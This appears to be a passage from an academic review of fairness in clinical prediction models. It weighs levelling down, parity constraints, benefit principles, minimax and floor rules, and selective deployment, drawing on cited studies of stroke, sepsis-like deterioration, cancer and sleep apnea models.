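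Developers can also satisfy a parity rule without collecting any data, by making the model worse for the group it serves better. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A parity rule rewards degrading the model as much as recruiting patients from the other group, so it encourages recruitment only if the developer would lose more from a worse model than it would spend on a better one. Even then, the result depends on how doctors react. In the economic model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, an equal-accuracy mandate can leave both groups worse off.

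Better data are sometimes hard to get, however much money is available. Grote and Keeling give the example of an academic hospital in Central Europe, which will probably have few Black patients. It could pool records with hospitals elsewhere or collect far more data from the Black patients it has, but privacy law restricts both. Collecting more data from a small group also increases its members' privacy risk, so they face either worse predictions or less privacy.

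Supporters could reply that the rule is meant as a threat, which ideally leads the developer to fix the model before anybody loses an alert. Hardt and colleagues' advice fits this reading, since they treat adjusting a model's outputs as a last resort. But if nobody can improve the model for the protected group, the incentive argument gives no reason to make it worse for anyone else. If somebody can, today's unprotected patients would bear a loss so that the developer will do better for future protected patients. Some people might accept that exchange if the loss were small and brief, but it is hard to reconcile with a doctor's duty to the current patient.

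### Rationed care

The levelling-down objection has less force when patients compete for a scarce resource. If a transplant programme wrongly gives one patient a low score, another patient gets the kidney, so reducing errors against one group usually benefits someone in that group.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, defend equal error rates for this kind of allocation. They want patients with comparable clinical need to have comparable chances of being correctly prioritized. Their measure extends the concordance index, which is the probability that a model gives the higher risk score to whichever of two patients has a stroke, heart attack or other event first. As with the AUROC, a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculate the index separately for each combination of groups, which shows how well the model ranks patients from different groups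 who are in the same queue.

| Model | Groups | Both patients from first group | Both from second group | First group's patient has event first | Second group's patient has event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year stroke risk | Black, white | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| PREVENT, cardiovascular disease | Men, women | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Death, sex included as a feature | Men, women | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
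| Death, sex left out | Men, women | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |

The stroke model ranks patients about equally well within each group. When it compares a Black patient with a white patient, it is right 83% of the time if the Black patient has the stroke first, but 62% of the time if the white patient does. If care were rationed by its rankings, white patients would lose places they should have had. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's risk calculator, ranks women against each other more accurately than it ranks men against each other. In a shared queue, however, women who need care first are more likely to be placed behind men than men who need care first are to be placed behind women. Comparing accuracy within each sex would suggest that PREVENT serves women better.

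The results for death come from 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county, all aged 50 or over. When a woman dies before a man, the model that includes sex ranks her as higher risk less than half the time. Leaving sex out raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points in these pairs and lowers it by about 16 in pairs where the man dies first. Accuracy becomes almost equal in the two kinds of pair, and the ranking within each sex hardly changes. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that raising one group's scores will in general improve accuracy in one kind of pair and worsen it in the other, so in a queue this kind of correction moves priority from one group to the other. However, if men die earlier on average, even a well-calibrated model will tend to rank men higher, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the model is mistaken.

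Wang and colleagues justify their measure with two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. Under fair equality of opportunity, people should have equal chances to succeed regardless of background. Under the difference principle, inequalities are justified only if they benefit the least advantaged. The first supports equal error rates fairly naturally, although Rawls had jobs and public offices in mind. The second fits poorly because it permits a gap whenever the worst-off do better with it than without it, so it would not require a hospital to suppress alerts when no protected patient gains. Wang and colleagues also argue against using calibration to judge a queue, since calibrated scores can rank patients badly. They overstate this slightly, because patients with higher calibrated scores have more events on average. But a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly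 calibrated and useless for setting priorities.

Equalizing error rates can still lead to more deaths when care is limited. Suppose a rapid response team can visit only 200 patients, and the hospital currently sends it to the 200 with the highest scores, 60 of whom deteriorate. To equalize sensitivity, the hospital would move about 33 visits from unprotected patients at 20% risk to protected patients at 10% risk, which would bring sensitivity to about 57% in both groups. The team would reach about three more deteriorating patients in the protected group and about seven fewer in the unprotected group, for a total of roughly 57 instead of 60. Supporters and opponents can disagree about whether a fairer distribution justifies reaching three fewer patients, but opponents can't call the sacrifice pointless here, because the rule helps some protected patients.

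Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, use this difference to decide when fairness is at issue. They call a prediction "polar" if one end of the scale is always better for the person being scored. In positively polar decisions, such as allocating donor organs or intensive care beds, patients want a high score. In negatively polar decisions, such as involuntary commitment, quarantine or screening for child abuse, they want a low one. A prediction is "non-polar" if the patient just wants it to be right. A patient deciding whether to take a statin, or choosing between a stent and bypass surgery, has no reason to want a high risk score or a low one.

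Paulus and Kent argue that justice settles conflicting claims, and that non-polar decisions involve no such conflict, because the doctor and the patient both want the most accurate estimate and one patient's accurate estimate takes nothing from another. They would therefore include race in the model when it adds important information. They think that leaving it out often harms minority patients most, because the predictions then mostly reflect the majority. They would not use race to ration care, even if it improved efficiency. Faulty data can harm a group in polar and non-polar decisions alike, so they want developers to check performance in each group and fix any problems. But for non-polar decisions they consider an unbiased model sufficient.

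Even for polar decisions, Paulus and Kent don't firmly endorse equal error rates. They say a developer can either exclude race and variables that serve only as proxies for it, or leave the model unchanged and adjust its results until they meet a parity criterion. These approaches can conflict, because adjusting thresholds by race requires knowing each patient's race. They add that there is no agreement on which parity criterion defines fairness.

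It is sometimes hard to tell whether a decision is polar or non-polar. Doctors use the same equation for kidney function to choose drug doses and to decide who joins a transplant list. The ward's alerts look non-polar, because an accurate warning for one patient doesn't remove another's, but the patients compete for a team that can only be in one place at a time. Wang and colleagues agree that rankings across groups matter less when a service is cheap and available to everyone. So the rationing argument supports some form of parity in allocating organs, intensive care beds and overstretched teams, but gives little reason to require it of a statin calculator.

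### Egalitarian replies when nobody gains

The levelling-down objection is aimed at what the philosopher Derek Parfit called telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. A telic egalitarian has to say that the ward is better in one respect after the hospital suppresses 20 correct alerts, although it is better for nobody. Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, object to inequality because of how it arises, usually through some injustice. Holm interprets the demand for equal error rates as deontic egalitarianism and argues that this gives its supporters a reply to the objection. They can say that the hospital wrongs its protected patients by serving them worse than others with the same claim, without saying that the ward improves when everyone gets the worse service.

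The reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but it gives no reason to suppress the alerts. If the hospital wronged protected patients by keeping poor records on them, missing more emergencies among other patients doesn't correct that wrong. On the deontic view, the cause of the gap also matters. Hoche and colleagues think that a disparity due to clinical or biological characteristics, such as different prevalence, is not unfair but calls for care in using the model. They would usually correct other statistically significant gaps, but not ones too small to disadvantage anyone. A rule that every gap must be closed ignores these distinctions.

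*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* tests egalitarianism with an imaginary screening tool for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Trained graders find 90% of the patients who need a specialist, regardless of ethnicity. The tool finds 97% in one ethnic group and 100% among everyone else. A strong egalitarian has to forbid the tool because it creates an inequality. For every 100 patients who need a specialist, the ban would mean missing seven more in the ethnic group and ten more outside it. A moderate egalitarian can allow the tool while insisting that the inequality is a real wrong that obliges the developers to keep improving the tool. The moderate position seems much easier to defend, and it does not require equal error rates before a hospital can use a model.

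Egalitarians could also write the limit into the rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. In the ward, sensitivity for unprotected patients would have to stay at 65%. The hospital could lower the protected group's threshold to try to reach the same sensitivity, but if the extra false alarms harmed those patients more than the extra detections helped them, the gap would have to remain until the records improved.

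Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down as a default, but they consider another defence of it, in which a shared loss pushes society to change. Well-served groups often have more money and political influence, and they may take little interest in a problem that only affects others. If their own patients started to miss out on early treatment, they might demand better data for everyone. This is the one argument that could justify levelling down when nobody gains immediately, because the loss would be a means to a later gain.

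Levelling down could create public pressure for better models only if the patients it harms noticed. A patient whose alert the hospital suppressed has no way of knowing that a fairness rule was the reason help came late. These patients would also need the power to change how hospitals collect data, and a better model would have to be achievable soon enough to make up for the harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers in fair machine learning don't currently do the measurement, reporting or analysis that would justify levelling down in practice. A hospital that wants public pressure could instead publish its unequal error rates, which would inform people without withholding anyone's alert.

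## The case against making any patient group worse off for parity

Opponents of parity constraints think that a hospital wrongs its patients when it suppresses correct alerts to equalize error rates. Their argument rests on beneficence, the duty to act for each patient's good:

1. A clinician owes each patient the best judgment available about that patient's condition.
2. A parity constraint can lead a hospital to withhold a better prediction that it already has.
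3. Withholding that prediction helps no other patient.
4. So the constraint wrongs the patient who gets the worse prediction.

The invented ward fits every step, because suppressing 20 correct alerts for unprotected patients helped no protected patient.

The conclusion depends on step 3, which is easy to overlook. Doctors often give one patient less than the best possible care because another patient needs them more, and few people would say that this wrongs the first patient. The argument therefore supports only a weak version of the benefit principle, which forbids a hospital from making a group worse off when nobody gains. Some researchers lean towards a strong version, which forbids making any group worse off even if another group gains. The strong version needs a further reason, because when another group gains, the patients who lose cannot complain that their loss was pointless.

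### The levelling-down objection

The levelling-down objection to telic egalitarianism, which comes from Parfit (1991) in *Equality or Priority?*, long predates the use of parity constraints in medicine. In Parfit's (1997) example, a telic egalitarian has to accept that blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one respect, even if it gave no blind person sight.

The objection relies on what Mittelstadt and colleagues call the person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes are good or bad because of how they affect people, so a change that is better for nobody cannot be an improvement. The philosopher Larry Temkin disputes this in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. If wicked people were happier than good people, many of us would think this bad in one respect, even if making the wicked less happy would not benefit the good. If that is right, inequality could also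 be bad in one respect even when reducing it benefits nobody.

Most egalitarians have a simpler reply. They value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down is always worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this reply inadequate, because a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about what counts as an improvement. This matters for moral theory, but a hospital only has to decide whether to suppress the alerts, and on that question Parfit and these egalitarians agree.

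The medical argument also applies to deontic egalitarians, who escape Parfit's objection. Steps 1 to 4 are about what the hospital owes its patients, so a deontic egalitarian still has to explain why the hospital may withhold a warning it owes a patient.

The bioethicist Dan Brock brought the objection into debates about health. He argued that equal health outcomes would be a doubtful goal even if a society could achieve them. Norheim, in *A note on Brock*, agrees that levelling down is never good all things considered, but he does not give up on equality. He suggests judging a population's health by an index that combines the average with extra weight for the least healthy. Making someone worse off can never raise such an index. If sensitivity for the ward's protected group counted double, for example, the weighted average would fall from 48% to 40% when the hospital suppressed the alerts.

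In *The ideal of equal health revisited*, Norheim and Asada define fairness as equal health between groups, unless equality requires making someone less healthy or technology cannot improve health any further. Both exceptions apply in the ward, where the developers have tried and failed to improve the model for the protected group. So even some committed defenders of equal health accept the weak benefit principle.

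### The lung cancer example

Mittelstadt and colleagues' hypothetical lung cancer model illustrates the difference between a justified correction and levelling down. The model predicts who will develop lung cancer, and it wrongly labels more Black patients than white patients as low risk. The cause could be unrepresentative training data, incomplete records, or medical devices that work less well on darker skin. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in minority patients, which delayed their treatment.

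To find more cancers among Black patients, the hospital starts by relabeling as high risk those whose low-risk label is least certain. Some of them will have unnecessary scans, and the model's overall accuracy falls. Mittelstadt and colleagues think this is worthwhile, because an unnecessary scan does much less harm than an undiagnosed cancer. As the hospital relabels more patients, each additional cancer it finds comes with more false alarms, and at some point relabeling stops being worthwhile. Mittelstadt and colleagues admit that where to stop is a matter of judgment.

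The gap may still remain at that point. If the hospital closed it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, it would miss some of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

Adjusting a model for one group also needs some caution. According to *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, it makes sense when an analysis has shown that the model underdiagnoses that group, and when follow-up is low in risk and likely to bring a large benefit. It also helps to have a person check each referral. In bowel cancer screening, for instance, a specialist nurse assesses whether a patient is fit for a colonoscopy before it goes ahead.

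Even a well-chosen adjustment may not reach parity, because the best achievable performance can differ between groups. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of abdominal ultrasound, which produces more distorted images in obese patients. Unless it can get better images, a hospital may be able to equalize performance only by making the model worse for everyone else.

### From the weak version to the strong one

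Medical AI researchers have made both versions of the argument. Zong and colleagues make the weak version. They warn that lowering performance for the better-served group may violate both beneficence and nonmaleficence, and that making a model worse for every group clearly violates them. They still think equal performance matters when patients compete for intensive care beds, because one patient's loss can then benefit another.

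Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen come closer to the strong version. In a 2025 article in NEJM AI, they argue that medical diagnosis demands "a focus on accuracy, not fairness". Tan and Benos (2025), in their rebuttal *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, describe the proposal as saying that developers should make the model as accurate as possible in each subpopulation, using traits such as race where they help, and should put this ahead of equity between groups.

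Tan and Benos reply that the proposal depends on groups that nobody has defined. Race is a social category with no consistent genetic basis, and African populations are more genetically diverse than those of any other continent, so a model that treats "Black" as one group may work poorly for many of its members. Smaller groups would be more precise but would leave fewer patients in each to train on, and recording more traits makes it easier to identify people in anonymized data. These are serious practical problems, but none of them is a reason to make a model worse for a group it serves well, so Tan and Benos could accept the weak benefit principle without withdrawing any of their objections.

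Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) turned the idea into an algorithm in *Fairness without Harm*. Their method trains separate models for different groups where this helps, and it gives each group two guarantees. Write *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*) for the error that group *g* gets from model *h*, *h*<sub>0</sub> for a generic model that ignores group traits, and *h*<sub>g</sub> for the predictions meant for group *g*. The guarantees are

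*R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>)

*R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g′</sub>) for every other group *g′*

Under the first condition, a group does at least as well with its own predictions as with the generic model. Under the second, it would not do better using another group's predictions. Neither condition requires equal error rates, so a model could be far more accurate for men than for women and still meet both.

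Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, apply similar reasoning to replacing one model with another. They call a wider gap harmful if some group lost performance in the process, and harmless if every group did at least as well as before. In its strictest form, their test for a new model is

min<sub>k</sub> [AUROC<sub>k</sub>(new) − AUROC<sub>k</sub>(old)] ≥ 0

where *k* runs over the groups. The group that gained least must not have lost anything, and overall performance must not fall either. Belhadj and colleagues also allow a looser form, in which developers weigh the smallest group gain against the overall gain.

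One study compared three chest X-ray models, trained on about 238,000 images and tested on 3,403. The baseline model used only the image, the second also received the patient's self-reported race, and the third was trained to discard any information about race in the image. For lung lesions, adding race improved the AUROC overall and in every racial group, but widened the gap between groups. Discarding race narrowed the gap but lowered the AUROC for at least one group, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest gap would have left that group worse off.

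Belhadj and colleagues admit that their test may favour large groups, because improvements for these groups raise the overall score most. It may also miss harm to very small groups, since they left out any group with fewer than five positive or five negative cases. They recommend using the test alongside other fairness measures.

### When extra information makes a group worse off

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) show in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that telling a model a patient's age, sex or race can make some groups worse off, although many developers assume it can only help. They trained a model to detect sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, once with the patient's age and sex and once without.

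| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell by one percentage point. The model made about 15 fewer mistakes in four of the groups and about five more among women over 60 and men under 30. Those five extra mistakes could be chance, and the figures come from the patients used to train the model. But Suriyakumar and colleagues saw the same effect in test patients. They also built clinical models from six datasets, using logistic regression (a standard statistical method) with a simple adjustment for each trait. In four of the six, adding the traits significantly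 raised the error rate for at least one group or left it worse off than it would have been with another group's predictions. They used a lenient 10% threshold for significance, so the recurrence of the problem matters more than the exact count.

One of their invented examples shows how this happens. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model that doesn't use age or sex does best by classifying everyone as healthy, which produces 50 errors. The developers then add one adjustment for being young and another for being female. To flag the young men and the older women, the model has to raise its risk estimate for both traits, so it flags the young women as well. Errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are among young women, whom the old model always classified correctly.

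This loss came from an ordinary attempt to maximize the model's average accuracy, not from a parity constraint. Opponents of parity therefore cannot assume that telling developers to maximize overall accuracy will benefit every patient.

The loss is also avoidable. The hospital could keep the old model for young women and use the new one for everybody else, which would eliminate the errors. Using the new model for young women makes them worse off and helps nobody, so even the weak benefit principle forbids it. When a hospital knows a patient's group and can run several models, one group can gain without another losing, so the weak and strong versions of the principle nearly always recommend the same thing.

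Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this remedy on a model that predicts death among intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex reduced overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". Giving these two groups the generic model removed the harm. In some cases, a separate model for each group did better still. For Black women, the model with race and sex was wrong 55.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and a model trained only on Black women reduced the error by more than 30 points.

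Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a clinical model should include race only when there is evidence that it improves predictions. They still want hospitals to record race, because otherwise nobody could check how well a model works for each group. Their position addresses part of Tan and Benos's worry about race-based models, but not the part about privacy.

### Choosing a baseline

Both versions of the benefit principle forbid making a group worse off, so they need a baseline, as the duty not to harm does. Suppose that without a model, the ward's nurses would notice 30 of the 80 deteriorating unprotected patients, and the hospital could eventually build a model that finds 60. The hospital now suppresses alerts until its current model finds only 32.

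| Baseline | Unprotected patients found | Effect of suppressing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses without a model | 30 | Gain of 2 |
| Model the hospital already has | 52 | Loss of 20 |
| Best model it could build | 60 | Loss of 28 |

With the lowest baseline, the principle gives no grounds for objection. The highest baseline is too demanding. Almost every hospital falls short of the best model it could build for any group, and by this standard it would harm its unprotected patients whenever it spent money on better records for the protected group. The middle baseline fits step 1 of the argument, which refers to the best judgment available.

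But the middle baseline makes the strong version depend on which model a hospital adopts first. Suppose the ward could use either of two models for everyone. One finds 52 unprotected and 8 protected patients, and the other finds 48 and 10. Under the strong version, a hospital using either model may not switch to the other, because moving to the second would make unprotected patients worse off and moving to the first would make protected patients worse off. The strong version also provides no basis for choosing if a hospital has neither model. The weak version permits either choice, so the hospital would need some other principle to decide.

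### Clinicians and developers

Step 1 is about a clinician treating a particular patient, but the company that builds a model never meets the patients and chooses one product for thousands of people. Public health programmes make similar choices. For example, a screening programme that starts at the same age for everyone serves some people less well than a good doctor would, but it doesn't obviously wrong them. Perhaps, then, developers should think mainly about justice between groups.

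*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) argues that a state weighing the benefits of medical AI against its harms has to consider who bears the harms. Better average outcomes are not enough, on this view, if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer structural injustice. A loss to a disadvantaged group therefore counts for more than the same loss to a privileged one, whereas the strong benefit principle treats the two losses alike.

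Still, developers cannot ignore the clinician's duty. A surgeon's duty to use clean instruments would mean little if the department that sterilizes them had no such duty. Similarly, a doctor cannot offer the best available judgment if the hospital has deliberately replaced a good model with a worse one. The duty seems to bind whoever has the better model and withholds it. It applies much less strongly to what a company builds next. A company may spend its research budget on the protected group even if the money could have improved predictions for other patients, because those improvements are not yet available to anyone.

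A hospital that chooses a model for a population must also choose by averages. Suppose a new model finds 60 of the 80 deteriorating patients instead of 52, but misses three whom the old model would have caught. Those three are worse off, and if step 1 ruled out every change that left somebody worse off, no hospital could replace a model. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply to groups on average and not to each person. It is more reasonable to read step 1 as a duty to give patients the best chance the hospital can, given what it knows beforehand.

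### Unjust starting points

The strong version forbids giving any group less than it has now, which is hard to defend when the starting point is unjust. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention triage systems that use the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they are, and so underestimate the needs of groups that have had less access to care. Suppose such a system gives 80 of 100 places in a care programme to white patients and 20 to Black patients, and a corrected system would divide them 65 to 35. The strong version seems to rule out this correction because white patients would lose 15 places, even though they had those places only because the system misjudged who was sickest.

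A defender of the strong version can answer that it protects the accuracy of predictions for each group, not the group's places in care. The corrected system predicts illness more accurately in both groups, so neither is worse off in this respect. This is a sensible answer, but the principle then no longer covers the allocation of scarce care, where groups' interests conflict most.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unfair advantage sometimes means taking something from the people who have it. Many American colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's teams than on women's and cannot afford to raise every team to that level, so fairness may require cutting the men's budgets. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't think this reasoning extends to cancer screening, because finding a man's cancer doesn't prevent a hospital from finding a woman's. That is true as long as there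 are enough scanners and radiologists for everyone flagged. When there are not, follow-up scans are limited like the sports budget, and a strict rule against making any group worse off would preserve whatever division of scans the hospital started with.

### Deciding which gaps to correct

Hoche and colleagues give developers a way to handle these conflicts without adopting the strong version. Their framework asks developers to start by choosing a measure that suits the clinical task. For their model of circulatory failure they chose sensitivity, because a missed failure can kill. To calculate each group's gap, they drew 100 random samples of test patients and compared the group's median sensitivity with the median for everyone else.

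Statistical significance alone is a poor test of whether a gap matters, because Hoche and colleagues' test compares the two sets of 100 results, and drawing more samples would make even a trivial gap significant. The decision therefore has to depend mostly on the size of the gap and its consequences. Hoche and colleagues ask how many patients the errors affect, how dangerous the errors are, and how common the condition is in the group. If a hospital will see very few patients from a group, and correcting the model would make it less accurate overall, the correction may do more harm than good. Hoche and colleagues would then have the hospital document the problem and restrict the model's use for that group.

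In the Bern data, the model missed more circulatory failures among patients under 65 than among older ones. Hoche and colleagues considered this acceptable in principle because younger patients face less risk of a serious outcome when the model is wrong. Strict equality would require correcting this difference even though the better-served patients were also the more vulnerable.

They did narrow the gap for neurological patients, for whom the model found only 48% of circulatory failures. The cause was the label, which defined circulatory failure partly as blood pressure below a fixed level, although doctors deliberately keep neurological patients' blood pressure high. Raising that level by 10 mmHg for these patients increased sensitivity to 63% and cut the gap from 35 to 19 percentage points. Recalibrating the scores and training separate models had not helped.

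The correction also made the model slightly worse for respiratory patients, a loss that Hoche and colleagues accepted. The weak version of the benefit principle allows this because neurological patients gained a great deal, but the strong version forbids it if the hospital must use one model for everyone. The hospital knows why each patient was admitted, though, so it could use the corrected model for neurological patients and keep the old one for respiratory patients.

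## The case for helping the worst-served group first

Hoche and colleagues' correction for neurological patients satisfied neither strict equality nor the strong benefit principle. Many people would still approve of it, because the model had served neurological patients far worse than it served the respiratory patients, for whom it became slightly less accurate. On this view, a hospital may make a model worse for one group only if the change improves care for a group that the model serves worse.

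Helping the worst-served group first is close to Parfit's Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. On this view, equality has no value in itself, so there is no reason to accept a loss that helps nobody.

### The minimax rule

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, turned this priority into a rule for choosing a classifier. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write the basic version as

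*h*\* = argmin<sub>h</sub> max<sub>g</sub> error<sub>g</sub>(*h*)

For each candidate model *h*, the developer finds the error rate of the group *g* that the model serves worst. The rule selects the model with the lowest worst-group error rate. The size of the gap between groups doesn't appear in the formula.

Diana and colleagues show that a minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model with equal errors. If some model has an error rate of 30% in every group, the minimax model has an error rate of 30% or less in its worst-served group, and so in every other group. A developer who still wanted equality could add errors to the minimax model for the better-served groups. Martinez and colleagues prove a similar result, and leave it to policymakers to decide whether to do so.

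Diana and colleagues train such a model through a game between a "learner" and a "regulator". In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's error, so mistakes in badly served groups count for more in the next round. The final model picks at random among the models from all the rounds, which a hospital might dislike because two identical patients could get different predictions. The final model can be used without knowing a patient's group. The groups can also overlap, so the method can protect Black women as well as Black patients and women.

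An example shows how the rule differs from the alternatives. A hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, currently uses model X, and could switch to Y or Z.

| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error | Worst group's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20 points |
| Model Y | 16% | 26% | 21% | 26% | 10 points |
| Model Z | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

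Model X has the highest overall accuracy. A hospital following the strong benefit principle would also choose X, because both alternatives make group A worse off. Under minimax it would choose Y, and under strict equality it would choose Z. The weak benefit principle rules out only Z, which causes 200 extra errors in group A and prevents none in group B, so the hospital could choose either X or Y.

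If Y were not available, plain minimax would rank X and Z equally, since the worst group's error is 30% under both. Martinez and colleagues therefore consider only models on the Pareto front, a condition they call "no unnecessary harm". Z fails this condition because X is better for A and just as good for B. With three or more groups, several models on the front can still tie for the lowest worst-group error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimizing the error of the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on.

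The choice between X and Y arises only if both groups have to share a model. Diana and colleagues note that when a hospital can use the best available model for each group separately, doing so already satisfies minimax.

### Setting a floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate constraint, a floor that every group must reach. The developer chooses a measure that matters for patients, such as sensitivity in cancer screening, and decides how low it may fall in any group. The developer then tries many combinations of group-specific thresholds and discards any that another combination beats on both accuracy and the lowest group's rate. From those that remain, the developer takes the most accurate one in which every group reaches the floor.

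In the invented ward, sensitivity was 65% for unprotected patients and 40% for protected patients. A floor of 60% would require the hospital to find 12 of the 20 deteriorating protected patients instead of 8. It could do this by also flagging 40 of the protected patients who score 10%. About four of them would deteriorate, and false alarms among protected patients would rise from 32 to 68. Nothing would change for unprotected patients. Suppressing alerts for unprotected patients would bring the hospital closer to meeting a parity rule but would not help it meet a floor.

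Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on census income data by raising the minimum share of people in each group for whom the model predicts a high income. The disadvantaged group's rate climbed until it reached the other group's, and then both rose together. They also tried "partial levelling up", which raised the rate for women as far as an ordinary parity rule would have but left the rate for men alone, and this preserved more accuracy than the parity rule did. Closing the gap completely reduced accuracy more, and they acknowledge that levelling up usually loses more overall accuracy than a parity rule for the same reduction in the gap. They report results on the training data because the results on new data were noisier.

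A floor on sensitivity alone is not enough, because a model could meet it by flagging everybody. Diana and colleagues instead minimize overall error while keeping each group's rate of missed cases under a limit. The limit is equivalent to a floor on sensitivity, and minimizing overall error discourages false alarms.

It is harder to decide what the floor should apply to and how high it should be. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up doesn't settle what the floor should apply to, just as egalitarianism doesn't settle what should be equal. A floor of 40% would change nothing in the ward, and one of 90% would cause far too many false alarms for the protected group. Once a group has reached the floor, the hospital also has no reason under this rule to improve that group's care further, whereas minimax does provide one.

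### When more treatment makes a group worse off

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) offers some formal support for priority rules. It shows that no group's acceptance rate falls when a decision-maker gives more weight to the worst-off group, whereas the advantaged group's rate can fall when the decision-maker gives more weight to equality. The proof assumes that acceptance never leaves a person worse off than rejection, which is often true of loans but not of medical treatment.

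This assumption fails in the drug example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, where the patients have cancer and one year to live. Measured in disability-adjusted life years, treated patients who get side effects lose the equivalent of 0.8 years of full health, which is worse than the 0.4 years untreated patients lose. Treated patients without side effects lose none.

To see what equal treatment rates do, suppose each group has 100 patients. 60 majority patients and 30 minority patients have a 70% chance of avoiding side effects, and everyone else has a 40% chance. Treatment has an expected value of −0.24 for patients with a 70% chance, which is better than no treatment, and −0.48 for the rest, which is worse.

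| Rule | Minority patients treated | Majority patients treated | Minority average | Majority average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to benefit | 30 | 60 | −0.352 | −0.304 |
| Treat equal shares | 45 | 45 | −0.364 | −0.328 |

Equal treatment rates narrow the gap in outcomes from 0.048 to 0.036 but leave both groups worse off. Doctors give the drug to 15 minority patients it will probably harm and withhold it from 15 majority patients it would probably help.

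A maximin rule chooses the policy that gives the worst-off group its best expected outcome. It applies minimax reasoning to benefits instead of errors. No policy can give the minority a better average than −0.352, so the rule rejects equal treatment rates. But maximin also needs the Pareto condition, because if doctors treated only 30 majority patients, the majority's average would also be −0.352, and maximin alone would rank that policy as highly as the original one.

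### Using a model only for the groups it serves well

A hospital can use a model for some groups and not others. Group B's error rate under model X is 30%, but doctors working without a model might be wrong about only 25% of B's patients. The hospital could then use X for group A and leave group B to the doctors, which is better for both groups than model Y. If the doctors were wrong about 40% of B's patients, leaving B to them would harm the group.

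Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend this approach using the example of a model that Cambridge researchers built to predict the course of breast cancer under different treatments. The researchers trained it on almost a million women and released it only for women. About one man develops breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and differences in hormones and symptoms make it hard to apply women's data to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that the model helps women now and leaves men's care as it was. Including men could have led to inappropriate treatment for them, and waiting for enough male data would have denied a very large number of women the benefit.

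Their second case is harder because the patients left out have suffered historic injustice. Google's DermAssist app, which identifies skin conditions, drew on a model trained on 16,530 samples, only 46 of them from the darkest skin type. Only one of the 4,146 validation samples came from that skin type. Nobody has published evidence of how well the app works for dark-skinned patients in practice. If it would still do them more good than harm, despite more false alarms, Vandersluis and Savulescu want everyone to have it, with separate accuracy figures for each group. If it would do them more harm, they would offer it only to light-skinned patients while Google urgently collected more data. Dark-skinned patients would meanwhile need easier, subsidized access to dermatologists and a clear explanation of why they could not use the app.

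Critics can object that patients who are already worse off would have to wait longest. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a strict rule against this would also deny women the breast cancer model until men had one. They argue that limiting the objection to cases of historic injustice doesn't avoid the problem, because men of African descent are more likely than white men to get breast cancer. So the objection cannot be absolute, but that doesn't settle the melanoma case. They concede that there may be fewer legitimate reasons for the missing melanoma data, that Google could presumably afford to collect it, and that the benefit to light-skinned patients remains unproven.

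Selective deployment could also weaken the incentive to include minorities at all, since a company could sell the cheaper majority version and promise the rest later. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that the delay has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan on time. Their proposal depends heavily on that enforcement. They reply that minorities are already at a disadvantage, because companies can sell products that perform worse for them without disclosing it.

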